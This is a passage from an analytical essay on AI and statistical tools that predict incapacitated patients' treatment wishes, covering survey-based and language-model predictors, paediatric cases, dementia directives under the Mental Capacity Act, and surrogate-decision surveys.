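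A false belief about survival is the same kind of mistake as walking to a restaurant without knowing it is closed, which Evans and colleagues built into their model. It is easier to correct here because the Swiss survey asked people what they believed. A designer could use those answers to estimate what each person would have chosen with accurate information. Telling respondents the survival rate before asking for their preference would be more reliable, but that requires a new survey. Either way, the designer makes the normative assumption that an informed answer represents a patient better than an uninformed one. Few people would object, since doctors are expected to inform patients who can still decide for themselves.

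Other features of the question make its answers a doubtful target for prediction. It did not mention comfort care, so some people may have thought that the alternative to resuscitation was being abandoned. It also concerned a cardiac arrest in the person's current state of health, which 85% of the participants in the couples study rated as good or better, but a doctor in an intensive care unit needs to know what someone would want when seriously ill. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* reports a broader criticism by Herington and Kluger, who say that preferences people express outside structured care planning tend to be unreliable.

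This also affects the comparison with partners. A husband might tick "yes" to resuscitation because he misunderstands the odds. His wife, who knows he would refuse if he understood them, would be counted as wrong for predicting refusal, while the model would be counted as right for reproducing his misunderstanding.

### Judging one patient by others like them

Even an accurate prediction may seem an unfair way to decide for an individual. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a treatment decision should reflect the patient's own values, not correlations with race, age or socioeconomic status. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, reviewed 16 publications and found more arguments against these tools than for them. One argument against them is that people form and revise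 their preferences by reasoning, which a prediction from group membership ignores. Another is that people may care about how others decide for them as well as about the decision itself.

Supporters of preference prediction accept part of this. Brian Earp and colleagues, whose work Funer and Hempeler discuss, agree that respecting autonomy involves more than giving patients the treatment they prefer. They argue that respect comes in degrees. Following a patient's explicit instructions shows the most respect, but when there are none, acting on a good estimate of the patient's preferences is still better than ignoring them.

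A hospital that refuses to use group data still relies on a prior. If it resuscitates everyone who has left no instructions, it treats each of them as if they wanted resuscitation. Judging by the Swiss answers, that is wrong for 35% to 41% of people. The policy may still be right, because wrongly withholding treatment is so hard to undo, but it takes no more account of the individual than a PPP does.

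Many patients seem willing to have their wishes predicted. Refolo and colleagues describe a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want doctors to use a predictor if a car accident left them without capacity, and 15.2% would not. In another study, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates were in favour. Some of the surrogates worried that hospitals might use a predictor to limit expensive treatment or that it would be biased against minorities. People who object could say so in an advance directive, but those who never write one would not have that protection.

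The worry about minorities is strongest when a model learns from medical records. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. This reflects mistrust of medicine as well as cultural differences in what people want. A model trained on these orders would learn that Black patients are less likely to refuse resuscitation, without distinguishing those who want it from those who never had a conversation they could trust. Forcing the model to recommend orders at the same rate for every group would not solve the problem, because it would also erase real differences in preference. Ahmad suggests penalising the model more for wrongly recommending that doctors withhold treatment than for wrongly recommending treatment, since families and doctors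 can still reconsider treatment.

Survey data avoid part of this problem because researchers ask people directly what they want. But a survey can represent only the people who answer it. Meier and colleagues warn that theirs may include too few people from especially vulnerable groups, and only 13 of the 667 people in the couples study spoke Italian. A predictor could do badly for such a small group with little effect on its average accuracy. For example, if a model were right about 72% of the majority but only 44% of a minority making up 5% of patients, it would still be right about 70.6% of patients overall, despite doing worse than a coin toss for the minority. Designers therefore need to report accuracy for each group, and to survey enough people in small groups to measure it.

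### Why hospitals do not use one

No hospital is known to use a PPP. Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues wrote in *Patient preference predictors revisited* (October 2025) that no clinic had adopted one in the 18 years since the original proposal. In March 2026, Funer and Hempeler still described the research as the first studies of whether the technology is feasible.

Ferrario and colleagues blame the design of PPPs rather than poor accuracy or the ethical objections. They think researchers have designed PPPs as substitutes for advance directives, producing a few general preferences that are supposed to apply in every setting. PPPs designed this way share a well-known weakness of directives, which often do not fit the decision at hand. After a severe brain injury, for instance, a family may have to decide within days whether to continue treatment when nobody knows how far the patient will recover.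 Knowing that the patient, while healthy, probably wanted to be resuscitated does not settle that decision. Ferrario and colleagues propose designing the tools around particular decisions, such as those in neurological intensive care, and around the people who have to make them together.

It is also unclear whether a PPP would make things easier for families, which was one of Rid and Wendler's main aims. A daughter may feel relieved if the prediction matches her own view. But in the earlier calculation, the prediction would differ from the surrogate's view in 43% of cases, and she might then feel worse about whichever choice she made.

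Hospitals would also struggle to check whether the predictions were correct, because many of the patients concerned never regain capacity. Those who do could provide a better test than a questionnaire. Delirium often passes, so researchers could record a prediction and a relative's guess while a patient was confused, without acting on the prediction, then ask the patient after recovery what they would have wanted. They could explain the real risks and alternatives before the patient answered, to avoid judging the prediction against an answer based on a misunderstanding.

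## Predicting a patient's wishes from their own records

A survey-based predictor gives the same answer for everyone whose age, religion and circumstances match. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose a *personalised patient preference predictor* (P4) that uses the patient's own records instead.

Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman who had a cardiac arrest at home and is still in a vegetative state six months later. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue artificial feeding. A survey might show that most young women like her would refuse it, while a P4 might find signs in her own writing that she would want it to continue.

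### What the model would learn from

The P4 would be a large language model given extra training, called *fine-tuning*, on text by or about one person. The model keeps its general language ability, but its output shifts towards the views and phrasing in that text.

The easiest material to collect is what S wrote for other purposes, such as emails, blog posts and social media posts. Developers could add her health records, her purchases and transcripts of conversations with her doctors. While she still had capacity, she could also have answered questions about hypothetical treatments, or used an app that made her choose between, say, a longer life and less pain. After she lost capacity, her family could answer questions about her. In one version, the developers would first train the model on population surveys to form the prior, then update it with S's records.

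Earp and colleagues would let patients decide which sources to include. A patient could exclude social media posts from more than ten years ago, or refuse a P4 altogether. If S never gave permission, her relatives might give it for her, or the developers might use only what she had made public. The model could run on a local computer, so nobody would have to upload her private messages.

Developers would then give more weight to the sources that best predict treatment choices. A simple method is to train the model on the medical questionnaires several times and on the shopping history only once. Nobody yet knows which sources should get more weight, and repeated training on a document makes the model more likely to reproduce it, even if it is a poor guide to the decision. A patient may also exclude the most informative source. Earp and colleagues would respect that choice, even if it made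 the predictions somewhat less accurate.

Doctors and relatives could then ask the model about the decision they face. It would predict which treatment S would want, how she would want others to decide for her, and how certain and strong these preferences are. If S cared only slightly about the treatment but very much about sparing her parents distress, she might want them to choose. Patients' views on how others should decide for them can depend on what they know. Earp and colleagues cite evidence that only 21.8% of patients still give priority to involving their family after learning that relatives often do not know what the patient wants.

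Sharadin, a critic of the proposal, points out that politeness and word choice often affect a language model's output, so the way someone phrases the question may change the answer. Language models can also give wrong answers in confident language, so Earp and colleagues want the P4 to calculate and report its uncertainty. A reported probability of 80% is useful only if such predictions are right about 80% of the time, and developers can check this only on people whose wishes they already know.

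### What exists and how to test it

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, published in April 2026, Earp and colleagues say they are working on a detailed prototype but have not yet completed or formally tested it. They describe Starke and colleagues' Swiss model as similar to a P4, but that model learned from other people's questionnaire answers rather than by fine-tuning a language model on anyone's writing.

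The 2024 proposal relied on less direct evidence. A model fine-tuned on the published work of three of its authors picked up their style and arguments, and other language models have predicted people's film ratings. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that it is "no small leap" from these results to life-and-death decisions.

They plan to test a P4 as researchers already test surrogates, by having it predict what people who still have capacity say they would want. Relatives and other predictors would predict the same people's answers for comparison. Where possible, researchers would also study patients who were close to losing capacity. The model would use only data from before the loss, and researchers could check its predictions against what the patients said shortly beforehand and after recovering. What patients say after recovering may not match what they wanted before, because a serious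 illness can change what a person wants.

This test also does not match the P4's purpose. Earp and colleagues now agree with another critic, Schwan, that the P4 should predict the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, which is not necessarily the one the patient would choose. For example, it should not reject intravenous drugs because the patient had a morbid fear of needles. If a volunteer with this fear refused the drugs in the test, a P4 working as intended would be marked wrong. Somebody also has to decide that the fear is an obstacle to the patient's values and not one of them, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour cannot supply this kind of normative assumption.

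### Fifteen people train a stand-in

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler version of the idea. They built ACPAgent, a prototype that recommends whether its user should receive cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), and asked 15 people in Singapore to train it in four workshops. Participants were aged 41 to 68, and most had personal or family experience of a life-limiting illness.

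Participants first told the system which daily activities mattered to them and what they wanted from their care, such as avoiding suffering or not being a burden. They also rated how they would balance a longer life against pain and against cost. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives who disagreed. In each one, they chose for or against CPR, read ACPAgent's recommendation and reasons, and said whether they agreed. Their feedback went into the prompt for the next scenario. The underlying model, GPT-4o, was not fine-tuned on their data.

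Participants agreed with 65 of the 75 recommendations, or 86.7%. In nine of those cases, however, they had chosen the opposite before seeing the recommendation.

| Measure | Decisions out of 75 |
|---|---|
| Participant agreed after reading the recommendation | 65 (86.7%) |
| Recommendation matched the participant's earlier choice | 56 (74.7%) |
| Most common choice in each scenario matched the participant's choice | 53 (70.7%) |

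The last row shows how often a rule that gave every participant the most common answer would have been right. This rule has the advantage of hindsight, because the most common answer comes from the participants' own choices. Even so, a difference of three decisions among 15 people is too small to show that ACPAgent had learned much about each of them.

The 86.7% figure is even weaker evidence of predictive accuracy, because participants accepted ACPAgent's recommendation in nine of the 19 cases where it contradicted their own choice. If ACPAgent had tossed a coin and given equally persuasive reasons, it would have matched their choices about half the time and persuaded them in about half of the remaining cases, for an agreement rate of about 74%.

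Agreement shows that people found the recommendations and reasons acceptable, which matters for a tool that helps them plan. One participant said the agent helped her put her feelings into words. Changing one's mind after reading a good reason may also be an improvement. Another participant said she would choose CPR, assuming she would return to normal, unless the system described the likely suffering. But agreement alone doesn't show whether the system identified a person's values or persuaded them to agree. One participant also complained that the agent was too agreeable.

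Researchers could separate the two by giving some participants recommendations based on another person's settings. If agreement stayed high, it would mostly reflect persuasion. They could also ask everyone again a few weeks later, without showing the recommendation. An unconscious patient cannot review a recommendation, so the relevant measure for a P4 is how often it matches a choice the person made independently.

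### What the 85% figure measures

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* describes a larger study, in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind used two-hour interviews to simulate 1,052 people and compared the simulations' answers with the people's own. The simulations scored about 85% on questions from the General Social Survey, an American questionnaire about attitudes and behaviour. This is better evidence of prediction than ACPAgent's agreement rate because the participants were not judging the simulations' answers.

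But the simulations did not match 85% of people's answers. The researchers divided the share they matched by the share that participants themselves repeated two weeks later:

normalised accuracy = simulation's agreement with the person / person's agreement with themselves

If people repeated 80% of their answers, a score of 85% would mean that the simulation matched 68% of their answers. Dividing by the repeat rate is a fair test of the simulation, since some mismatches occur because people change their answers. A doctor deciding whether to withhold treatment also needs the raw match rate, which is the chance of matching what the patient would say.

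Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% is a normalised score, meaning accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers, while the usual figure for surrogates, 68%, is raw accuracy. If patients repeated 80% of their own answers, a figure used here only for illustration, surrogates would also have a normalised score of 85%. The two accuracy figures also come from different questions, so they cannot be used to judge whether surrogates or simulations are more accurate. A fair comparison would have relatives and simulations answer the same medical questions and score both in the same way.

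The interviews also differ from the records a P4 would use. Anyone who can complete a two-hour interview can say whether they want resuscitation, so the simulation would be most useful for situations nobody had thought to ask about. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, the Oxford philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani adds that the researchers put each interview directly into the model's prompt. Years of emails might not fit in a prompt, and she expects fine-tuning on them to be less accurate.

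### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani argues that a P4 is unnecessary if a patient's records show what they wanted, and unhelpful if they do not. Her example is Alice, who is unconscious with brain damage after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived.

Suppose that a month before the crash, Alice told a close friend in a message that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and dependent on a machine. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but her family could learn the same thing by reading the message. They would also see that it was recent and part of a long, serious conversation, details that fine-tuning discards. On this argument, giving important documents extra weight in training also makes little sense, because anyone who knows which documents are important can read them.

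Suppose Alice never wrote anything relevant. The P4 would still produce an answer, based on patterns in the data used to train the original model. Perhaps people who order Chinese food and watch horror films are slightly more likely to refuse life support. The prediction would then rest on what other people want, as a survey-based prediction does, but her family might believe it reflected Alice's own wishes.

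A patient's records can also conflict. Alice might have spent years repeating her church's teaching against withdrawing life support, then confided her doubts to a friend while still telling her family what they wanted to hear. A P4 would probably reproduce the view that appeared most often, even though she no longer held it.

Marchegiani proposes a *patient preference retriever* instead. It would search the records for passages close in meaning to the doctor's question and show them word for word, with the date, the source and a link to the original. It would sort them into evidence for and against the treatment and leave the conclusion to the family and doctors. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because a search for views on life support could also reveal an affair. She suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first.

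### Many weak clues

The dilemma is less convincing when the records contain many weak clues and no clear statement. Suppose a patient initially has a 50% chance of refusing treatment, and each clue shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5 toward or away from refusal. A single clue for refusal raises the probability only to 60%. If the records contain eight clues for refusal and four against, all independent, the odds of refusal are 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, which is a probability of 84%. That would pass the 77% threshold for withholding resuscitation in the earlier example, even though a daughter reading the same twelve passages might reasonably conclude that her father was undecided.

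So a model could add something even though people can read the relevant evidence themselves. But it would have to account for which clues were independent. If the father wrote all eight passages in the fortnight after a funeral, they might express a single mood and should count only once. The odds would then be 1.5 to 1.5⁴, and the probability of refusal would fall to 23%. The daughter could see this from the dates, while a fine-tuned model might learn from all eight passages without discounting the repetition. A better design would use a retriever to find and date the clues, and a separate statistical model to weigh them.

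The weights given to a patient's remarks would still have to come from other people. To know that a remark multiplies the odds by 1.5, researchers need to know what treatment other people who made similar remarks would choose. Marchegiani would probably not accept remarks interpreted through this population-based response model as personal evidence, because she requires records that directly express the patient's own values.

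Her own retriever does not fully meet that standard. In the sample results for Alice, registering as an organ donor counts as evidence against life-sustaining treatment, and an email saying that faith is important to her counts as evidence for it. Neither record mentions life support, so sorting them this way relies on assumptions about what donors and religious people usually want.

Earp and colleagues had already answered a similar worry from Starke and Jox, that a P4 would fall back on the most common views in its original training data. They replied that this depends on how developers fine-tune the model, and that only experiments can show how often it happens. They also suggested that a P4 could give reasons, for example by citing an email in which a man said he would never want to live as his friend's father did after a stroke. A family could evaluate that reason, but a language model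 can invent a plausible email, so somebody would need a retriever to find the original.

To test the dilemma directly, researchers could collect records from volunteers with capacity, ask them questions about treatment, and train the P4 on the records after deleting every passage about medical care. They could then compare its predictions of the volunteers' answers with those of a model given only each person's age, sex and similar facts. If the P4 did no better, the weak clues would be adding nothing, but if it did clearly better, the records would contain useful information that no single document states.

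### A directive is an act of choice

An accurate prediction may still lack the authority of a decision. In the order Funer and Hempeler set out, surrogates are guided first by wishes the patient expressed, then by presumed wishes, which others have to infer, and last by the patient's best interests. Expressed wishes include those from *advance care planning*, a series of conversations about future treatment. The PPP and the P4 estimate presumed wishes, so a directive takes priority over their predictions.

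One reason for this order is that a directive is usually better evidence. The patient considered the question and answered it, while a P4 has to infer the answer from other evidence. If this were the only reason, enough other evidence could outweigh a directive.

The other reason, which would apply even if the P4 were never wrong, is Buchanan and Brock's argument that a directive is an act of deciding as well as evidence of the patient's wishes. Similarly, if a woman leaves her house to her niece in her will, a court does not give it to her nephew just because a model predicts that she would have preferred him. Evidence can still show that a directive is forged or does not cover the present situation, but a prediction that the patient would have chosen differently does not cancel the choice.

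This argument also applies to the retriever. Marco Annoni, another critic of the P4, holds that respecting autonomy requires a specific act of self-determination, but most private messages express only an attitude. Marchegiani replies that some messages do record a decision, such as a long exchange in which someone decides to become an organ donor. She argues that a retriever can find these messages even if they are few.

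Earp and colleagues accept this order but doubt that encouraging more people to write directives will be enough. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points to decades of limited uptake and cites a review that found no evidence that advance care planning influences end-of-life treatment decisions or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler agree that the results have been mixed, but see this as a reason to build better digital tools for planning. If making a P4 accurate takes more effort than helping people complete directives, they would prioritize the directives.

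A directive also doesn't help if nobody follows it. One man in Sim and colleagues' study recalled that his mother had said she wanted a quiet death, but in the panic of her final hours he told the doctor something else. He already knew what she wanted, so a prediction would have added little, but a clear record at the bedside might have helped.

The two approaches could also work together. Ballantyne and Style propose that a P4 could draft an advance directive for the person to correct and approve while they still have capacity, a suggestion Earp and colleagues welcome. Once approved, the directive would record the person's choice rather than a prediction. But people may approve whatever the draft says, as ACPAgent's users did in nine of the 19 cases where it contradicted them. The P4's prior would then go into the directive under the patient's signature. Asking people for their own answers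 before showing them the draft, then discussing any differences, would reduce this risk.

### Children who have not yet become the person to predict

Substituted judgment means choosing what someone would have chosen with the capacity they once had, but a child may never have had the capacity to make the decision. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, consider whether a model could instead predict what the child will want later. They call such a model a *paediatric personalised patient preference predictor* (P5).

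Their main example is Hannah, a 12-year-old with heart failure caused by treatment for leukaemia. Her doctors recommend a heart transplant and expect her to die within months without one. She understands this, refuses the operation and says she will not change her mind. The example is based on the real case of Hannah Jones in Britain, who later accepted a transplant and said at 18 that she was glad she had changed her mind.

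A P5 could use a *digital life model*, which starts from a person's present values, personality and relationships and simulates how their outlook might change in different futures. It would also use data on how similar people responded to comparable situations and how their responses differed from what they had expected. Since most children have left fewer relevant records than adults, data about other people would probably influence the result more.

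Wilkinson and colleagues think a P5 might be most useful for children who have some ability to decide but not full capacity. Doctors generally respect the decisions of young people who do have capacity, although courts have sometimes overridden their refusal of life-saving treatment. For children with little or no ability to decide, the usual standard is the child's best interests. A P5 cannot support substituted judgment in the adult sense, because the future adult has no preferences yet. It could still help judge the child's best interests, for instance by predicting whether she would come to accept a treatment she now resists.

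Ethicists disagree about how much future regret should count. Some argue that young people have "a right to be wrong" if they are well informed and have thought carefully about the decision. Wilkinson and colleagues hold that a confident prediction of regret is a reason against following the child's wishes, but not necessarily a decisive one.

The treatment may also create the preference that seems to justify it. Hannah Jones said at 18 that she was glad of the treatment, but she could say so only because she had survived. If she had continued to refuse and died, she could not have approved of or regretted the decision as an adult. A model trained on former patients' statements would therefore have data only from survivors, which would bias it towards treatment.

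With other decisions, the child survives either way, but researchers can observe only one of the two futures. For example, a 15-year-old who wants cosmetic surgery might grow up to be glad she had it, but if her doctors refuse, she might grow up to be glad she did not. If a P5 predicted both outcomes correctly, its predictions would give her doctors no reason to prefer either choice.

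## Dementia: when present wishes differ from earlier ones

Doctors treating a person with dementia may have two sets of wishes to consider, one in a document the person signed years ago and the other in what the person says and does today. If the two conflict, somebody has to decide which to follow, and predicting either set more accurately will not settle that choice.

### Margo's directive

The best-known case is Margo, a woman with advancing dementia whom the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed. She is sociable, clearly enjoys her life and has expressed no wish to die. Suppose that before her illness she signed a directive refusing life-prolonging treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

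Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, starts from two ways of looking at a person with dementia. Margo's doctors can consider her as she is now, or her whole life, of which dementia is the final stage. What is best for her today may not make her life better overall, and may be the opposite of what she asked for earlier.

Dworkin thinks the whole life should count, and his argument depends on three claims. One is that Margo is still the same person, since he holds that personal identity survives dementia. Some philosophers instead hold that someone with no important connections of memory and personality to her former self has ceased to exist, and that a new person has taken her place. If they are right, the directive is one woman's instruction about another woman's medical care.

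Dworkin also thinks we respect people's autonomy because making their own choices lets them shape their lives according to their character and convictions. In his view, Margo can no longer do that, so her directive is the only autonomous decision available about her treatment.

The remaining claim is about Margo's welfare. Dworkin distinguishes *experiential interests* in having pleasant experiences from *critical interests* in living the kind of life one believes to be good. Margo enjoys her days, which satisfies her experiential interests. But, as *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* explains the argument, it would be cruel to put her through a chapter of life that she did not want, even if she no longer remembers not wanting it. The doctors should therefore withhold the antibiotics for the sake of both her autonomy and her welfare.

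Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death, if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. One of her objections is that Margo was healthy when she signed and could not know what living with dementia would be like for her. If Margo expected misery, she made the same kind of mistake as the survey respondents who overestimated their chances of surviving resuscitation. Dresser's moral objection is that the person who will live or die is the Margo of today, and doctors should protect what matters to her.

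*Remaining True to Ourselves* describes a stricter version of this view, on which a patient's interests depend entirely on their present capacities. On this version, it would make no sense to protect the dignity or privacy of someone who can no longer understand either. That goes too far for many people, who would object to carers mocking a patient even if the patient did not notice.

Agnieszka Jaworska accepts much of Dworkin's framework, but in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* she disputes his claims that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests and that they have lost the capacity for autonomy. On her account, the capacity to value is what matters. Valuing something is more than wanting it, because a person who values it also thinks it is right to want it and would think less of herself if she stopped. Valuing does not require a grasp of one's life as a whole. Hawkins,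 in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, describes a patient who has lost much of her memory and any sense of her life as a whole but still cares deeply about certain things, even if she no longer comes to value new ones.

A retired cook with dementia might insist on helping in the kitchen and feel ashamed when the soup is bad. She may be unable to plan a meal or remember the recipe, but a carer or a robot could do this for her. On Jaworska's view, she is still directing her own life, and others only have to supply the means.

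Jaworska's argument does not settle what to do for Margo, because Margo could be content without valuing anything. If she only enjoys herself, Jaworska's argument does not affect Dworkin's. But if she still cares about her friendships, for example, and would think it wrong to abandon them, she has a present point of view that her earlier directive does not express.

| | Weight of the old refusal | Weight of present behaviour |
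|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Decisive, if it expressed her considered view of a good life | Shows what she enjoys, which cannot override the refusal |
| Dresser | Can be set aside while she enjoys and takes part in life | Decisive where it shows that she does |
| Jaworska | Weaker while she can still value things | Strong where it expresses values, weaker where it shows only pleasure |

### Why more data would not settle it

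A designer could try to write the dispute as a formula. Suppose that, by the values Margo held when she signed, treating her is worth −10, and that by what she enjoys now it is worth 6. If w is the weight on the earlier values:

value of treating = w × (−10) + (1 − w) × 6

Treatment is the better choice if w is below 0.375. Dworkin would set w at or near 1, and Dresser would set it near 0 while Margo is happy. A system could measure the −10 and the 6 very precisely by reading every letter Margo ever wrote and filming every hour of her day, but it would not learn anything about w.

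The two sets of rewards also have no common scale. Doubling every reward in one set would not change the choices based on that set alone, but Margo's behaviour doesn't show how large a unit of her old conviction is compared with a unit of her present pleasure. If the designer doubles only the −10, the cut-off for w falls from 37.5% to 23%. The weight is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be learned from observation, although here nobody has to assume that Margo made a mistake at either time.

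Parts of the dispute are factual, such as whether Margo would have signed her advance directive if she had seen a recording of herself on an ordinary day this year, and whether she still values anything or only enjoys it. Evidence on either question could change the mind of someone who accepts Dresser's or Jaworska's premises. It need not change Dworkin's mind, since he already grants that Margo is happy.

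### What the law says about Margo

The Mental Capacity Act covers almost exactly this case. Section 4, on best interests, requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings and values, in particular any relevant written statement the person made with capacity, and anything else the person would probably have taken into account. For decisions about life-sustaining treatment, the decision-maker must not act from a desire to bring about the person's death.

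Section 4 might not apply to Margo's refusal, because sections 24 to 26 deal separately with advance refusals of treatment. If her refusal is valid and applies to the situation, it has the same force as a refusal by a patient with capacity, and the doctors must not treat her even if they think treatment is in her best interests. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, she must have put the refusal in writing, signed it before a witness, and stated that it applies even if her life is at risk.

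Margo's present happiness might still matter in two ways. First, the refusal is invalid if she has done anything "clearly inconsistent with the advance decision remaining" her fixed decision. Parliament required capacity for a formal withdrawal but did not mention it in this clause, so lawyers can argue about whether cheerful behaviour in dementia counts. Second, the refusal does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that she did not anticipate her current circumstances and that they would have affected her decision. A doctor could argue that Margo never anticipated being happy, which is roughly Dresser's objection about knowledge. That argument would be much harder to make if Margo had written "even if I seem content".

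Under section 4, doctors in England and Wales have to consider a written request for treatment, but they do not have to follow it.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives a different answer in its General Comment No. 1 (2014), which interprets the right to equal recognition before the law. The committee rejects best interests as a standard for adults. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, it says others must act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences". The comment is guidance that courts do not have to follow.

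In practice, the two standards differ in what a decision can take into account besides the person's wishes. Suppose a resident with dementia keeps going out to the garden in icy weather. Under section 4, a carer may weigh the risk of a fall against her wish to go out. Under the committee's standard, the risk counts only as far as she would care about it, so a system would have to estimate both her attitude to falling and her chance of falling.

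The committee's standard is less help with Margo, because her recorded will conflicts with the preferences she shows now, and the comment contains no rule for choosing between them. The comment supports advance planning for times when people may be unable to communicate their wishes, but Margo communicates hers every day. It also says that the person should decide when a directive takes effect and when it stops, and should write that into the document. Both legal texts therefore give people who sign directives a reason to say what should happen if they turn out to be happy.

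### What nearly 6,000 people recommended

The legal standard is what the patient would want, but the people who apply it have their own views about dementia. In October 2026, Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues published an experiment on this in *JAMA Network Open*. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that each participant read two short cases about an 85-year-old in hospital with a sudden, severe illness. The patient was unconscious and had already depended on others for daily activities, but had dementia in only one of the cases. The researchers randomly varied other details, such as the patient's sex, the surrogate's relationship to the patient and whether the decision concerned a ventilator or a feeding tube. *Study Finds Dementia Influences Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Pieters, 2026) adds that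 they also varied the directive and the doctor's recommendation.

Participants then said what the surrogate should choose. HealthDay (2026) reports 5,965 respondents, of whom 2,004 cared for another adult. The table shows how often they recommended life-sustaining treatment:

| The patient's directive | Patient with dementia | Patient without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 38.9% |
| Requests life-sustaining treatment | 41.0% | 66.3% |
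| Requests comfort care only | 7.6% | 14.4% |

Patients with dementia who had asked for treatment in writing fared about as well as patients without dementia who had left no instructions. Both Pieters and Psychiatric News report a gap of about 19 percentage points between patients with and without dementia who had requested treatment, but the gap calculated from the table is 25 points. The smaller figure is close to the overall difference between the two groups (39.8% against 21.5%) and is probably an average over every kind of directive.

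Respondents gave a request for treatment at least as much weight when the patient had dementia as when the patient did not. When the percentages are converted to odds, the request multiplied the odds of a recommendation to treat by 3.8 for patients with dementia and by 3.1 for those without. But with no directive, the odds were 3.4 times lower for patients with dementia. This was nearly enough to cancel the effect of the request, which could make it look as if respondents had ignored the directive. In preference-learning terms, they updated on the evidence but started from a much lower prior for patients with dementia.

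The low starting point is not necessarily a prejudice. *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?* (Nicholas, Langa and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier survey that asked 1,445 American adults what they would want for themselves. About 68% would accept invasive treatment if it restored their current health, but only 27% would if they could not live independently afterwards. If nobody knows what a dependent patient wanted, it may be fair to guess that the patient would probably refuse, but that guess is much harder to defend once the patient has said otherwise.

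The researchers analysed explanations from 293 respondents in the 2021 survey. Of these respondents, 39% mentioned honouring the patient's wishes, 39% assessed the patient's quality of life, and 23% mentioned what they would want themselves. One wrote that with dementia "there's no hope of really having a good quality of life".

In the 2026 study, respondents went against 59% of the requests for treatment from patients with dementia, but only 7.6% of the requests for comfort care. This pattern fits neither Dworkin's position nor Dresser's. Someone who agreed with Dworkin would follow requests for treatment as faithfully as requests for comfort care. Someone who agreed with Dresser would want to know whether the patient was enjoying life, which the researchers did not tell respondents. They also left out how severe the dementia was and how likely the patient was to survive. Respondents had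 to make their own assumptions about all of this, and most seem to have assumed the worst.

### A system trained on these answers

Suppose a hospital trained a model on the 2026 responses and had it recommend whatever most respondents would. For patients without dementia, it would recommend treatment only to those who had requested it. For patients with dementia, it would recommend comfort care whether they had requested treatment, refused it or written nothing, because the percentage of respondents recommending treatment is below 50% in all three cases.

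A model trained on the earlier survey would make the opposite recommendation for people who had asked to live. In that survey, 72.5% of respondents followed a request for treatment from a patient with dementia, against 41.0% in 2026. For patients without dementia, the figures were 92.2% and 66.3%. The two surveys used different samples and vignettes. In the earlier one, the surrogate was always the patient's spouse, the hospital would give treatment unless somebody declined it, and some of the patients with dementia were physically healthy. It is not clear which of these differences mattered. But the difference between the surveys was at least as large as the effect of dementia in either, so the wording of a vignette could decide what a model recommends for a real patient.

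The model would also learn about the respondents. In the 2026 study, people who wanted life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it for the patient. In a conference abstract that appears to describe the same survey, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues report that doctors' recommendations and the hospital's usual practice also influenced the answers. The gap between patients with and without dementia was largest among respondents who cared for another adult. Carers may know more about what life with dementia is like, or they may have been thinking partly of the strain on families. A model trained only on the recommendations could not distinguish between these explanations.

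Real relatives may err in the other direction. Nicholas and colleagues cite a small study in which people with dementia and their spouses agreed moderately about end-of-life treatment, but the spouses often chose more aggressive care than the patients preferred. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, note that families often try to prolong a relative's life because of religious belief, guilt or unrealistic hopes of improvement. A model trained on strangers' answers to vignettes would therefore be poor at both predicting a wife's judgment and substituting for it.

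A designer could keep the useful part of the data by treating the directive as the correct answer where one exists and using the survey only for patients who left none, but this would not solve Margo's case. Respondents recommended comfort care for more than 92% of the patients with dementia who had asked for it, without knowing whether those patients were happy. A model trained on their answers would therefore give the same answer as Dworkin about Margo, although most respondents did not reason as he does.

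### How long a preference lasts

Dresser objects to old directives partly because people change. Prince and colleagues cite research in which only 70% of patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable over time.

Taken at face value, this makes a directive weak evidence of what the person would say later. If there are two options and 70% of preferences last, a directive matches the later preference 70% of the time. The best Swiss model was 70.6% accurate using questionnaire answers, without knowing what the person had decided. The main argument for putting directives ahead of predictions would then be that signing a directive is an act of choice.

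But some of the instability may be in the answers and not in the preferences. Suppose nobody ever changes their mind, but each person gives the answer that reflects their real preference only 82% of the time, because they are tired or misread the question. The two answers then match if both are right or both are wrong:

0.82² + 0.18² = 0.70

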